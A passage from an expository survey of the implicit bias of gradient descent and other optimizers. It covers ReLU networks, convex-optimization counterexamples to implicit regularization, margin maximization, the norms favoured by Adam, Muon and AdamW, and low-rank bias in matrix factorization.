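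Reaching zero loss takes far fewer neurons. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) proved in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* that, for n high-dimensional inputs with little correlation, a width of order log n is enough with high probability. The loss then falls exponentially at a rate of order 1/n. For exactly orthogonal inputs, they found that the rate lies between the orders 1/n and 1/√n. These results don't describe which solution the network reaches.

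### High-dimensional inputs

Random inputs with many coordinates are nearly orthogonal, but their inner products are usually too large for the theorem of Boursier and colleagues, which allows inner products only up to about the size of α. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this case for gradient descent with finite steps. They trained one or two neurons with the output weights fixed at 1 or −1.

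A single neuron with output weight 1 cannot fit a negative label. The best it can do is output 0, so an example with a negative label imposes the same inequality on the weights as the third example above. Here the minimum-norm solution is the smallest w that fits all the positive labels and outputs 0 on the other examples.

The theorem requires many more dimensions than examples. If the coordinates are independent with equal variance, their number must be at least a large constant times n², multiplied by the squared ratio of the largest label size to the smallest. The neuron must start with small positive outputs on all the examples, and the step size must be within constant factors of 1/V, where V is the total variance of the input coordinates. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−cn), for some constant c, the first step then switches the neuron off on all the negatively labelled examples,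 and it stays off on them. It stays active on the positively labelled examples, so training after the first step is linear regression on those examples alone.

If all the labels are positive, training finds the minimum-norm solution. Otherwise, the distance between the solution it finds and the minimum-norm solution is of order √(n₋/V), where n₋ is the number of negative labels and the constants depend on the label sizes. The cause resembles the frozen weight in the three-example problem. The first step pushes w away from each negatively labelled input, and later steps don't undo this push because the example no longer contributes to the gradient. The push is larger than the minimum-norm solution requires.

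Lai and colleagues describe the two solutions as remarkably close, and the absolute distance between them is small. But the minimum norm is of order √(n₊/V), where n₊ is the number of positive labels, so it shrinks at the same rate as the distance when the dimension grows. With similar numbers of positive and negative labels of similar size, the distance remains a roughly constant fraction of the minimum norm. The push is also proportional to the step size, which the theorem bounds from below as well as above. The distance is therefore partly an effect of finite steps and does not directly measure what gradient flow would do.

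With two neurons of opposite sign, one fits the positive labels and the other fits the negative ones. Each is pushed by the examples the other will fit, so the pair never exactly reaches the minimum norm. Extending this to more neurons requires a special initialization in which separate groups of neurons are active on separate examples. Random initialization can fail even with one neuron, because a neuron that starts inactive on a positively labelled example may stay inactive on it, leaving training at a local minimum.

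### Strongly correlated inputs

Boursier and colleagues believed the minimum-norm result would hold beyond orthogonal data, except in degenerate cases. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (Chistikov, Englert and Lazić, 2023) identifies a class of problems where it can fail. In these problems, a single "teacher" neuron supplies the labels, and every input makes an angle of less than 45 degrees with the teacher's weight vector. Chistikov, Englert and Lazić proved that, under mild conditions, gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network of any width reaches zero loss from a small balanced initialization. As the initialization shrinks to zero, the trained network converges to the teacher's function, with all its active neurons pointing in the same direction.

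For some sets of inputs, however, a network whose neurons point in two different directions also fits the data and has a smaller norm. Chistikov and colleagues give an exact condition on the angles for when this happens. Gradient flow from a small start does not find these smaller-norm solutions, which exist only because a wider network can combine several neurons to fit the data. They do not depend on the freedom that a label of 0 leaves, as the failure for the single neuron did. All the labels here are positive and the inputs span the whole space, so a single neuron with a fixed output weight of 1 would have only one zero-loss point.

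## Does the failure need a neural network?

The failures so far came from models that multiply weights together or pass them through a nonlinear activation, which makes the loss non-convex in the weights. Dauber and colleagues showed that neither feature is necessary. They built convex problems with two parameters in which gradient descent does not reach the minimizer nearest its starting point, and no fixed regularizer predicts which minimizer it reaches. They also distinguished the claim that training has a bias from the claim that this bias explains why the trained model predicts well.

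### A setting where fitting the data is not enough

Their setting is stochastic convex optimization. A learner receives a sample S of n examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution D, and chooses a point w in a ball. Each example z has a loss f(w; z) that is convex in w and has bounded slope. The training loss and the population loss are

F_S(w) = (1/n) Σ f(w; zᵢ) and F(w) = E f(w; z).

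The learner has to make F small but can only compute F_S.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this by starting at zero, taking one step for each of the n examples and returning the average of the points it visits. With step size B/(ρ√n), its expected population loss exceeds the best possible value by at most Bρ/√n, where B is the radius of the ball and ρ is an upper bound on the length of the gradients. This bound does not depend on the number of parameters d.

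An arbitrary minimizer of the training loss has no such guarantee. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, recount a simple construction by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Each data point is a string of d random bits, and its loss is the sum of wₖ² over the positions k where the bit is 1. With 10 data points and 10,000 positions, about ten positions will be 0 in every data point. Putting a weight of 1 on one of these positions and 0 elsewhere gives a training loss of 0 but a population loss of ½. Feldman later constructed problems where bad minimizers exist even when d is only proportional to the number of data points.

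Explicit regularization solves the problem. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that minimizing the training loss plus a suitable multiple of ‖w‖² also gives a low population loss. It was therefore natural to suppose that SGD succeeds because it regularizes implicitly. The setting is a fair test of this idea because the choice of algorithm matters here. In standard models of classification and regression, by contrast, Amir and colleagues point out that once the sample is large enough for learning, every minimizer of the training loss is a good predictor.

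### A sideways drift in the plane

Let A be the half-line of points (a, 1) with a ≥ 0, and let Σ be the matrix with rows (1, ½) and (½, 1). Dauber and colleagues use the function

f(w) = ½ min (w − v)ᵀΣ(w − v), with the minimum over v in A,

which is half the squared distance from w to A in a skewed geometry. It is convex, and it is zero exactly on A. The minimizer nearest to the origin is (0, 1).

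At the origin, the closest point of A in the skewed geometry is also (0, 1), but the negative gradient is Σ(0, 1) = (½, 1). The path therefore starts upwards and to the right. In the limit of small steps it follows

w₁ = ½(e^(−t/2) − e^(−3t/2)), w₂ = 1 − ½(e^(−t/2) + e^(−3t/2))

until t = log 3 ≈ 1.10, when it reaches (0.19, 0.62). From then on the closest point lies in the interior of the half-line, where the gradient has no horizontal part. The path goes straight up and ends at (0.19, 1), whose norm is 1.8 percent above the minimum.

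If A were the whole line, f would be (3/8)(w₂ − 1)², an ordinary regression loss, and gradient descent would go straight up to (0, 1). Removing the left half of the line keeps the loss at zero on the right half but tilts the gradient near the origin. The proof for linear regression doesn't apply here because it requires every gradient to be perpendicular to the zero-loss set, and the early gradients aren't perpendicular to it.

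Suggala, Prasad and Ravikumar (2018), in *Connecting Optimization and Regularization Paths*, had already given an example for gradient flow. Their function is (x + 1)²/(y + 100) for y > −100, and the flow starts at (2, 1). Every point with x = −1 is a minimizer, and the nearest to the start is (−1, 1). The flow keeps ½(x + 1)² + (y + 100)² constant, so it ends at y ≈ 1.022 instead. Suggala and colleagues also prove that, for any convex function with a minimizer, an explicit penalty on the squared distance from the start leads to the nearest minimizer as the penalty's weight goes to zero, which in this example is (−1, 1).

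The later construction also works with finite steps, and its endpoint is adjustable. If A is a short segment from (0, 1) to (θ, 1), with θ at most 0.025, the path moves past the right end of the segment and then converges to that end.

### No regularizer fixed in advance

The points (0, 1) and (0.19, 1) have zero loss in both the whole-line and half-line problems. Gradient descent ends at the first point in one problem and at the second in the other, so R must again have the same value at both. This rules out any strongly convex R, meaning one that curves upwards at least as fast as some positive multiple λ of the squared distance, because such an R would be lower somewhere between the two points, where the loss is also zero.

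The first theorem makes this quantitative. For every λ-strongly convex R with slope at most 1, there is a convex problem on which SGD, run for long enough, outputs a point w_S that is worse than some other point w_R:

F_S(w_R) ≤ F_S(w_S) and R(w_R) ≤ R(w_S) − cλ,

where c is a positive constant. This excludes more than exact minimization over the zero-loss set. Because w_R is at least as good on the training loss and strictly better on R, w_S cannot minimize F_S + μR for any positive weight μ.

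A second theorem extends the result to all admissible regularizers. A function R is admissible if

- its smallest value is 0,
- it is not constant over the nonzero points, and
- for every point w and every ε > 0, all points close enough to w have R above R(w) − ε.

The last condition (lower semicontinuity) means that a small change to a penalized point cannot remove most of its penalty. It excludes, for example, an R that is 0 almost everywhere and 1 on a scattered set of points that SGD never reaches. The proof rotates the planar example, much as in the ReLU argument. Each problem in the proof repeats a single smooth function, so the theorem also covers full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the examples at every step.

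Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021), in *SGD*, called this result "somewhat unsatisfactory", because the gap depends on R and can be vanishingly small. For the squared norm, the proven gap in the regularized loss is only about as large as the penalty's weight, which normally shrinks as n grows. SGD might therefore still approximately minimize a regularized loss.

### Letting the regularizer depend on the distribution

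The problem depends on R in these two theorems. Dauber and colleagues then let R depend on the distribution D, but not on the sample. To rule out such regularizers, a single D must be a counterexample to every R in the class. A distribution that always gives the same function cannot do this, because SGD then always reaches the same point, and R can be chosen to favor that point.

The construction starts with two piecewise linear functions on the plane. One step of size η from the origin leads to η(0, −¾) on the first function and η(−¼, −¾) on the second. Both functions are zero and flat at both points. The full problem has 5n separate planes, and so 10n parameters. Each example uses one plane and one of the two functions, both chosen at random.

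About 82 percent of the examples share their plane with no other example. Switching the function in such examples produces a second sample S′ that is exactly as likely as S. SGD ends at different points on S and S′, but both points have the same training loss on S. The squared distance between them is of order nη², which stays constant as n grows if η is proportional to 1/√n. By symmetry, R is at least as low at the output for S′ as at w_S, the output for S, at least half the time. When this happens, points between the two outputs fit S at least as well as w_S does, and a strongly convex R is lower at those points than at w_S.

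The resulting theorem covers step sizes up to C/√n, for a constant C > 2. For every λ-strongly convex R with slope at most 1, with probability at least 0.1 over the sample, there is a point w* with

F_S(w*) ≤ F_S(w_S) and R(w*) ≤ R(w_S) − λnη²/(100C).

At the largest step size the gap is λC/100, however large n is.

### When a bias explains too little

General regularizers are harder to rule out, because almost any algorithm has some bias. An algorithm that always returns a point in the unit ball has one, but in the random-bit example the ball also contains minimizers that predict badly. The test that Dauber and colleagues propose, described earlier, therefore looks at what they call the competitive set,

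K = {w : F_S(w) ≤ F_S(w_S) and R(w) ≤ R(w_S)}.

R explains generalization only if K is small, where size is measured by statistical complexity. A set K is (m, ε)-statistically complex if, for some distribution over convex losses with slope at most 1, with probability at least 0.1 over m examples, some point in K has zero training loss but population loss above ε. Choosing a point in such a set that fits the training data can therefore result in overfitting.

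Their broadest theorem gives a single distribution D that works against every R. With probability at least 0.1, the competitive set K is (2n, ε)-statistically complex with ε = 10⁻⁵nη²/C. The construction again uses many planes. In each plane that SGD visits once, it lands at random in one of two positions, so the output is a random corner of a high-dimensional box. At least half the time, the output is in the upper half of the corners ranked by R, in which case K contains at least half the corners. By Feldman's construction, a set of that size is statistically complex.

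The corners all have nearly the same low population loss on D, so this does not mean that K contains bad predictors for D itself. The bad predictions occur under a different distribution, which the definition allows because it concerns whether membership in K is enough on its own. Showing that SGD's output is good on D requires looking at the losses as well as the regularizer. The guaranteed ε is also tiny, though it does not shrink as n grows. At the largest step size with C near 2, it is about 0.00002, for losses that can vary by up to 2 over the ball.

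The theorem applies only when the dimension is at least proportional to the sample size. With far more examples than parameters, the training loss is close to the population loss everywhere in the ball, so staying in the ball is enough to explain generalization. Dauber and colleagues left open whether a strongly convex, distribution-dependent regularizer can always describe SGD in this case. They could rule it out in two dimensions only by allowing individual losses to be non-convex while their average stays convex. In that example SGD moves randomly inside a square, and once it leaves, one coordinate stops changing, much like the third weight of the ReLU neuron.

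All these theorems concern the average of the points SGD visits. Averaging pulls the output towards the starting point, so the group regarded the average as the harder case and expected the constructions to work for the last point too. Averaging also makes the bounds slow to take effect. In the planar example, the bound on the average's distance from its limit is 2640/(ηn), which falls below 0.024, the length of the segment in the proof, only when ηn exceeds 110,000.

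### Stronger separations

In Dauber and colleagues' setting, minimizing the training loss with a squared-norm penalty still achieves the optimal learning rate, even though SGD does not minimize that penalty. Kale and colleagues required only the population loss to be convex, which is enough for SGD's guarantee. In this broader setting, for any regularizer R fixed before seeing the data, they found a problem where minimizing the training loss plus R, F_S + R, leaves an excess loss that does not shrink with the sample size n, while SGD's excess loss falls like 1/√n. Choosing the weight on R after seeing the data does not help.

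In the main example, the population loss is smallest at e₁, the point with first coordinate 1 and the rest 0. Each data point has random bits and a sign, which is positive with probability 0.6. If the sign is positive, the loss increases with distance from e₁ along the coordinates where the bit is 1, and if it is negative, the loss decreases. With n training points and more than 2ⁿ coordinates, there is a constant chance that some coordinate's bit is 1 in every negative training point and 0 in every positive one. Moving one unit from e₁ along that coordinate lowers the training loss from 0 to about −0.4 but raises the population loss. A squared-norm penalty strong enough to prevent this also keeps the weights too far from e₁.

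Another possible explanation is stability, which means that replacing one training example barely changes the result. The examples of Dauber and colleagues are stable, so stability can explain generalization where their regularizers cannot. But *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Koren, Livni and colleagues, 2022) gives convex problems where stability fails too. With the standard step size and n training examples, one-pass SGD reaches a population loss within order 1/√n of the best, but its training loss exceeds the minimum by a constant amount. It therefore cannot be minimizing any reasonable regularized training loss. In these problems, each step worsens the fit to earlier examples, and later examples rarely correct this. The construction needs a dimension exponential in n, and the effect disappears if SGD samples its examples with replacement.

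### When the best fit is the wrong answer

Amir and colleagues showed that full-batch gradient descent may overfit after about n steps, the number SGD needs, and that in the worst case it needs about n² steps to match SGD. It does generalize with a small enough step size, which suggests that small steps regularize implicitly. The theorem on admissible regularizers rules out a fixed regularizer R as the explanation, but Amir and colleagues left open whether one that depends on the distribution could work.

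The earlier examples needed a number of dimensions exponential in the sample size n. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, 2024) reduced this to order n². *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) showed that gradient descent with standard settings needs a sample size that grows linearly with the dimension, as does the worst minimizer of the training loss.

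Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, then constructed problems with 6n parameters where, with probability at least one half, the training loss has a single minimizer and that minimizer overfits, as does every point whose training loss is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum. A preference among minimizers cannot help when there is only one. A successful learner has to choose a point with higher training loss, and there are always points that generalize with training loss within order 1/√n of the minimum.

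More training can therefore hurt. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni proved in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) that a second pass of SGD can raise the population loss to a constant level. This result and Burla and Livni's both concern losses with kinks. Overfitting is much slower for smooth losses, and the 2026 lower bounds do not apply to them.

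### Where optimization and regularization stay close

These worst-case results don't rule out a close link in particular model classes. For smooth, strongly convex losses, Suggala and colleagues proved that gradient flow stays near the regularization path, the solutions obtained as the weight on an explicit squared-norm penalty shrinks. Such a loss has only one minimizer, so this result describes the stages of training rather than a choice between solutions. For linear classifiers, *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) proves that if either the gradient descent path or the regularization path converges in direction, the other converges to the same direction.

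In the linear regression experiments of *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025), the coefficients during gradient descent closely resembled those of ridge regression as its penalty weakened. Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, cite a bound by Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani showing that, for certain linear models, gradient descent stopped at the right moment has at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge regression. But Stark and Steinberger also show that the best explicit penalty can come close to the optimal error, while the best early stopping cannot.

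## Do classification losses and other optimizers bring norms back?

In many of the counterexamples so far, training ends at finite weights, which can still depend on the path training took. With the logistic and cross-entropy losses used for classification, the weights instead grow without bound. This growth removes much of the path's influence, so the case for norms is strongest here. For linear models and many deep networks, a norm minimization problem governs the direction in which the weights grow.

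### Logistic loss on separable data

Let the labels yᵢ be 1 or −1, and let a linear model predict yᵢ as the sign of ⟨w, xᵢ⟩. The logistic loss of an example is log(1 + e^(−q)), where q = yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ is positive if the prediction is correct. The data are separable if some w classifies every example correctly. Scaling up such a w always lowers the loss, which is why the weights diverge.

The predictions, however, depend only on the direction of w. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent from any start, with a small enough fixed step size, converges to the direction of the solution of

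minimize ‖w‖ subject to yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 for every i.

This solution, ŵ, is the maximum-margin separator, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. It has the smallest norm of any weight vector that gives every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. So although training doesn't keep the norm small, it finds the direction that needs the least norm to reach those outputs.

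The reason is the exponential tail of the loss. When q is large, an example's weight in the gradient is about e^(−q), so the examples with the smallest q dominate. Suppose the inputs are (1, 2) and (3, 3), both with label 1, and the loss is e^(−q), which is close to the logistic loss for large q. The first step from zero is in the direction (4, 5), the sum of the two inputs. At w = (2, 4), the outputs are 10 and 18, and (1, 2) has about 3,000 times the weight of (3, 3) in the gradient. Later steps are nearly multiples of (1, 2), and their total length grows without bound, so they outweigh the earlier steps. The limiting direction is (1, 2), and ŵ is (0.2, 0.4).

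Unlike in linear regression, the starting point has no effect on the limit. But convergence is very slow. For almost all data sets, the distance between the normalized weights and their limit shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. Squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million, only halves the distance. Vardi cites a proof by Shamir that linear predictors generalize well long before they approach the limit, because they reach a large margin on most examples. He also notes that losses with a polynomial tail lead to a different bias.

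### Homogeneous networks

A network f(w; x) is homogeneous of order k if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by cᵏ. ReLU networks without biases have this property, with k equal to the number of layers. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied such networks once the training loss is low enough that the network classifies every training example correctly.

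Let ρ = ‖w‖ and qᵢ = yᵢf(w; xᵢ). Lyu and Li followed the quantity log(1/L)/ρᵏ, a smoothed margin that approaches the smallest qᵢ/ρᵏ as ρ grows. For the exponential loss L = Σ e^(−qᵢ), homogeneity implies that under gradient flow

dρ/dt = (k/ρ) Σ qᵢe^(−qᵢ) ≥ (k/ρ)·L·log(1/L),

which is positive when L < 1. The loss falls at the rate ‖dw/dt‖², which is at least (dρ/dt)². Dividing by L·log(1/L) gives

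(−dL/dt) / (L·log(1/L)) ≥ (k/ρ)·dρ/dt.

The left side is the relative growth rate of log(1/L), and the right side is that of ρᵏ. The smoothed margin therefore never decreases, and it rises whenever the weights change direction.

Lyu and Li then proved that every limit point of the direction w/‖w‖ is the direction of a KKT point of the problem

minimize ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢf(w; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

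At a KKT point, w is a linear combination of the vectors yᵢ∇f(w; xᵢ) with nonnegative coefficients, and the i-th coefficient can be positive only if yᵢf(w; xᵢ) = 1.

This left open whether the direction of the weights converges. For some smooth homogeneous functions, it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that it converges for networks built from standard homogeneous layers, including ReLU, convolutional and max-pooling layers, by showing that the path of w/‖w‖ has finite length. In their experiments, the margins of the CIFAR training images also settled in a DenseNet, which the theorem doesn't cover because it has biases and skip connections.

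In practice, training can still end far from the limit. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 epochs with a constant learning rate, and its normalized margin reached about 0.00018. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, but by then the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

### Networks that are only nearly homogeneous

Many networks in use are not homogeneous. In v·max(0, ux + b) + c, for example, tripling all the parameters multiplies the first term by nine but the output bias c only by three. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) handles such cases by requiring the deviation from homogeneity to grow more slowly than the leading term. As the weights grow, the network then approaches a homogeneous one, which in this example is v·max(0, ux + b).

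If the loss becomes small enough compared with the network's deviation from homogeneity, the weights converge in direction. If the network is also smooth, with gradients that become homogeneous in the same way, the limit is a KKT point of the margin problem for the homogeneous version of the network. The near-homogeneity condition allows residual connections, biases and activations such as GELU and SwiGLU, but it excludes softmax attention and normalization layers, so the theorem doesn't cover standard transformers.

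### KKT points that do not minimize the norm

The margin problem for linear models is convex, so every KKT point is a global minimum. For networks it is not convex, and Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) found in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that gradient flow can converge to the direction of a KKT point that is not even a local minimum.

One of their examples is a ReLU network with two hidden neurons, trained on the inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label 1. One neuron starts with a positive output weight and is active on both inputs. The other is inactive on both, so it never receives a gradient. The active neuron's weights grow without bound, and its input weights turn toward the direction (0, 1). When the network is rescaled to output 1 on both inputs, the active neuron has input weights (0, 2) and output weight 2, and the inactive neuron's weights are zero.

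The total norm is √8 ≈ 2.83, which is larger than necessary because the upward direction has only a small overlap with each input. Two neurons, each pointing along one input, would need a norm of only 1.97. Even letting the idle neuron supply a small share δ of the output on (−1, ¼) would lower half the squared norm from 4 to about 4 − 1.03δ, but training never makes this change.

With the squared loss, the frozen weight of a ReLU neuron remains part of the solution, and Vardi and Shamir used this to rule out every useful regularizer for a single neuron. With a classification loss, the frozen neuron's share of the total norm shrinks to zero. The training path still matters because it determines which neurons are available to reduce the norm.

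If all directions are equally likely for the starting weights, only about 0.6 percent of starts lead to this outcome. Moving the inputs closer to opposite directions makes the ratio of the two norms as large as one likes, but it also makes such starts rarer. Other examples by Vardi and colleagues don't need an idle neuron, though most of those require a specially chosen start. Their guarantees depend heavily on the architecture:

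| Network | What they proved about the KKT point that training reaches |
|---|---|
| Fully connected linear, any depth | Always a global minimum |
| Two-layer linear without shared weights | A global minimum if every hidden neuron has nonzero input weights in the limit; otherwise it may not be a local one |
| Two-layer ReLU without shared weights | A local minimum if no hidden neuron receives an input of exactly zero on any training example, but perhaps not a global one |
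| Diagonal with three or more layers | May not be a local minimum, even if all neurons receive nonzero inputs |
| Two-layer convolutional | May not be a local minimum, even if all neurons receive nonzero inputs |

In the diagonal case, training also doesn't always lead to a sparse solution. With three layers, weights of minimum norm give the coefficients with the smallest ℓ2/3 quasi-norm. But on the single input (1, 1) with label 1, training from weights all equal to 1 leads to the direction (½, ½), which has a quasi-norm of 1.41, compared with 1 for the sparse solution (1, 0).

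### A different norm for each optimizer

For linear classifiers, Gunasekar and colleagues proved in 2018 that steepest descent in any norm maximizes the margin measured in that norm. The inputs (1, 2) and (3, 3) show the effect. The gradient of the loss always has two negative coordinates, the second larger in size. Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss, therefore follows (1, 1). Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient, so it follows (0, 1). Rescaled to give both inputs an output of at least 1, the three solutions are:

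| Method | Solution | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm (largest entry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gradient descent | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Sign descent | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Each method has the smallest value in its own norm.

Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient changes slowly, the ratio is close to 1 or −1 and Adam behaves like sign descent. Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, takes a running average of the gradient matrix and sets all the nonzero singular values of that average to 1. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value.

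*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proves KKT results for Adam and Muon without weight decay. The norm in the margin problem is ℓ∞ for Adam and for sign descent with momentum (Signum). For Muon, it is the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices. Practitioners often use Muon for the matrices and Adam for the other parameters. The norm is then the larger of the ℓ∞ norm of the Adam parameters and the largest spectral norm of the Muon matrices, with the spectral norm multiplied by the ratio of Adam's base learning rate to Muon's. Changing that ratio therefore changes the regularizer.

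The theorems assume infinitesimal steps on the full data set, a smooth homogeneous network, and a learning rate that decays at a suitable speed. They also assume the weights converge in direction with a positive margin, which Ji and Telgarsky proved only for gradient flow. To test the predictions, Gronich and Vardi trained networks with one hidden layer to tell even digits from odd ones in 2,048 MNIST images, stopping when the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Normalized gradient descent reached the largest ℓ2 margin, Signum and Adam the largest ℓ∞ margins, and Muon the largest margin in its own norm. The same pattern appeared with ordinary ReLUs, which the main theorems exclude.

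The result for Adam also leaves out the small constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With the constant included, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent, because the gradients become much smaller than the constant as the loss goes to zero. Wang and colleagues proved in 2021 that a version of Adam with this constant, but without momentum, is biased towards maximizing the ℓ2 margin. Gronich and Vardi consider their own limit, which omits the constant, more realistic because the constant is usually negligible throughout training.

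### What weight decay adds

AdamW, a variant of Adam, also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that if full-batch AdamW converges, it reaches a KKT point of the problem

minimize L(w) subject to ‖w‖∞ ≤ 1/λ,

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. The theorem requires a learning rate that never increases and whose sum diverges, and a running average of the squared gradients at least as long as that of the gradients. The bound arises because Adam's push on a weight averages at most 1 in size, before multiplication by the learning rate, while the decay pulls back with strength λ|w|. No weight can therefore settle above 1/λ.

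Xie and Li proved the same result for normalized steepest descent with any norm and no momentum. The optimizer determines which norm is bounded, and the user sets the bound through λ. In ordinary gradient descent, the same shrinking instead amounts to the squared penalty described at the start.

Xie and Li call this bias implicit because the bound doesn't appear in the loss. But the bound exists only because the user adds weight decay, so it isn't evidence that training without regularization keeps a norm small. In their experiment with a small transformer on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, the largest weight kept growing under Adam. Under AdamW, it stayed within the bounds of 1 and ½ for λ = 1 and λ = 2 with three settings of the running averages. It exceeded them with the default setting, because AdamW then averaged the squared gradients over too long a period for the learning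 rate and weight decay used.

The theorem also does little to identify which solution AdamW selects when a model can fit its data with finite weights. Any zero-loss point inside the bound has zero gradient, so it meets the KKT conditions whatever its norm. The constraint matters more for the logistic loss on separable data, where the weights would go to infinity without it.

### Features and coordinate systems

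Even if we know the norm, we may not know what a network has learned. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Rich and the Simple* that the margin problem may have several KKT points and that we can't tell from the norm which features the network uses. They studied two-layer ReLU networks on data where one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two, so the best boundary is bent. Gradient flow learned a straight boundary that used one input coordinate, while sign descent learned a bent one that used both.

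The proofs assume unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss that is linear in the output. In experiments that relaxed these assumptions, Adam still learned the more complex boundary. It also outperformed stochastic gradient descent on six benchmarks in which a misleading feature is correlated with the label.

For the squared loss, the optimizer's norm is an even less reliable guide. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) compares nine optimizers on matrix factorization W = UVᵀ. Multiplying both U and V by the same rotation matrix Q leaves W and the loss unchanged. Gradient descent produces the same sequence of matrices W from the rotated start, but Adam does not, because it scales each coordinate using the squared entries of the gradient, and squaring them before rotating gives a different result from squaring them afterwards.

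Singh tests whether an optimizer defined by a norm respects the symmetry by checking whether rotating a matrix from the right leaves that norm unchanged. Rotation preserves the Frobenius and spectral norms, so gradient descent and Muon respect the symmetry. Sign descent does not, because it is defined by the ℓ∞ norm, which rotation can change. For example, rotating the row (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which lowers the ℓ∞ norm from 1 to 0.71.

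Two Adam runs can start with the same W, train on the same data and end at different matrices. No regularizer that depends only on W and the starting matrix can then single out both endpoints. The regularizer would also have to depend on the coordinates in which the factors are written.

Singh's main task was to recover a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from fewer random measurements than a general matrix would require. With each optimizer at its best learning rate, all four that respect the symmetry recovered the matrix better on average than the five that do not. Adam's relative error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 over a hundredfold range of learning rates. Gradually replacing Adam's separate scales with a single shared one reduced the error from 0.570 to 0.201.

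Muon was among the four, although its norm, the spectral norm, doesn't obviously favour low rank. The spectral norm depends only on the largest singular value, so adding more singular values of the same size doesn't increase it. The norm that describes Muon's margin in classification therefore doesn't explain its success here.

The same symmetry exists in transformers, where attention scores depend on the query and key weights only through their product. Singh rotated the query and key weights in copies of a transformer without changing the function they computed, then trained the copies. With gradient descent, they continued to compute the same function up to numerical noise. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56 percent.

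Symmetry alone does not determine whether an optimizer finds a low-rank solution. Signum lacks it but recovered the matrix almost perfectly when Singh lowered its learning rate slowly enough. An optimizer that Singh designed to have the symmetry had an error of 0.61, worse than Adam's, because it made small and large singular values grow at similar rates.

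## Does gradient descent minimize rank instead?

In the counterexamples to the nuclear norm, gradient descent ended at or approached a low-rank matrix. Razin and Cohen therefore suggested that matrix factorization minimizes rank. This is partly right, because gradient flow from a small initialization builds up a matrix one component at a time and often fits the data before it has added many. But this search can miss the lowest-rank matrix that fits the data.

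### Why large singular values grow faster

Any matrix W is a sum of components σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ, where σᵣ is a singular value and the unit vectors uᵣ and vᵣ are its singular vectors. For a factorization with L layers and a balanced start, Arora and colleagues proved that gradient flow gives

dσᵣ/dt = L·σᵣ^(2−2/L)·gᵣ, with gᵣ = −⟨∇f(W), uᵣvᵣᵀ⟩,

where f is the loss as a function of W. The number gᵣ is the pull of the data on the component, meaning how fast the loss falls as σᵣ grows. With one layer, the size of σᵣ has no effect on its speed. With two layers the speed is proportional to σᵣ, and with more layers it depends on σᵣ even more strongly.

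Suppose that two singular values start at 0.01, their singular vectors stay fixed, and the data always pull half as hard on the second as on the first. Arora and colleagues solved the equations for this kind of case:

| Layers | Second singular value when the first reaches 1 | Upper limit on the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | none |
| 2 | 0.100 | none |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.080 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.040 |

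With three or more layers, the second value stays below its limit however large the first becomes.

Their experiments showed the same pattern on a random 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 and on 10,000 film ratings. In deeper factorizations, the singular values stayed near zero for longer and then rose more abruptly, and fewer of them became large.

### Two singular values in closed form

For two layers and a fully observed matrix, the formula from Li and colleagues given earlier describes each eigenvalue separately. Let the target have 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and start W at α times the identity. The first eigenvalue rises at about log(1/α)/4 and the second at about log(1/α)/2. Between these times, W is close to a rank-one matrix:

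| α | Time | First eigenvalue (target 2) | Second eigenvalue (target 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.5 | 1.83 | 0.13 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5 | 1.99 | 0.02 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10 | 2.00 | 0.0005 |

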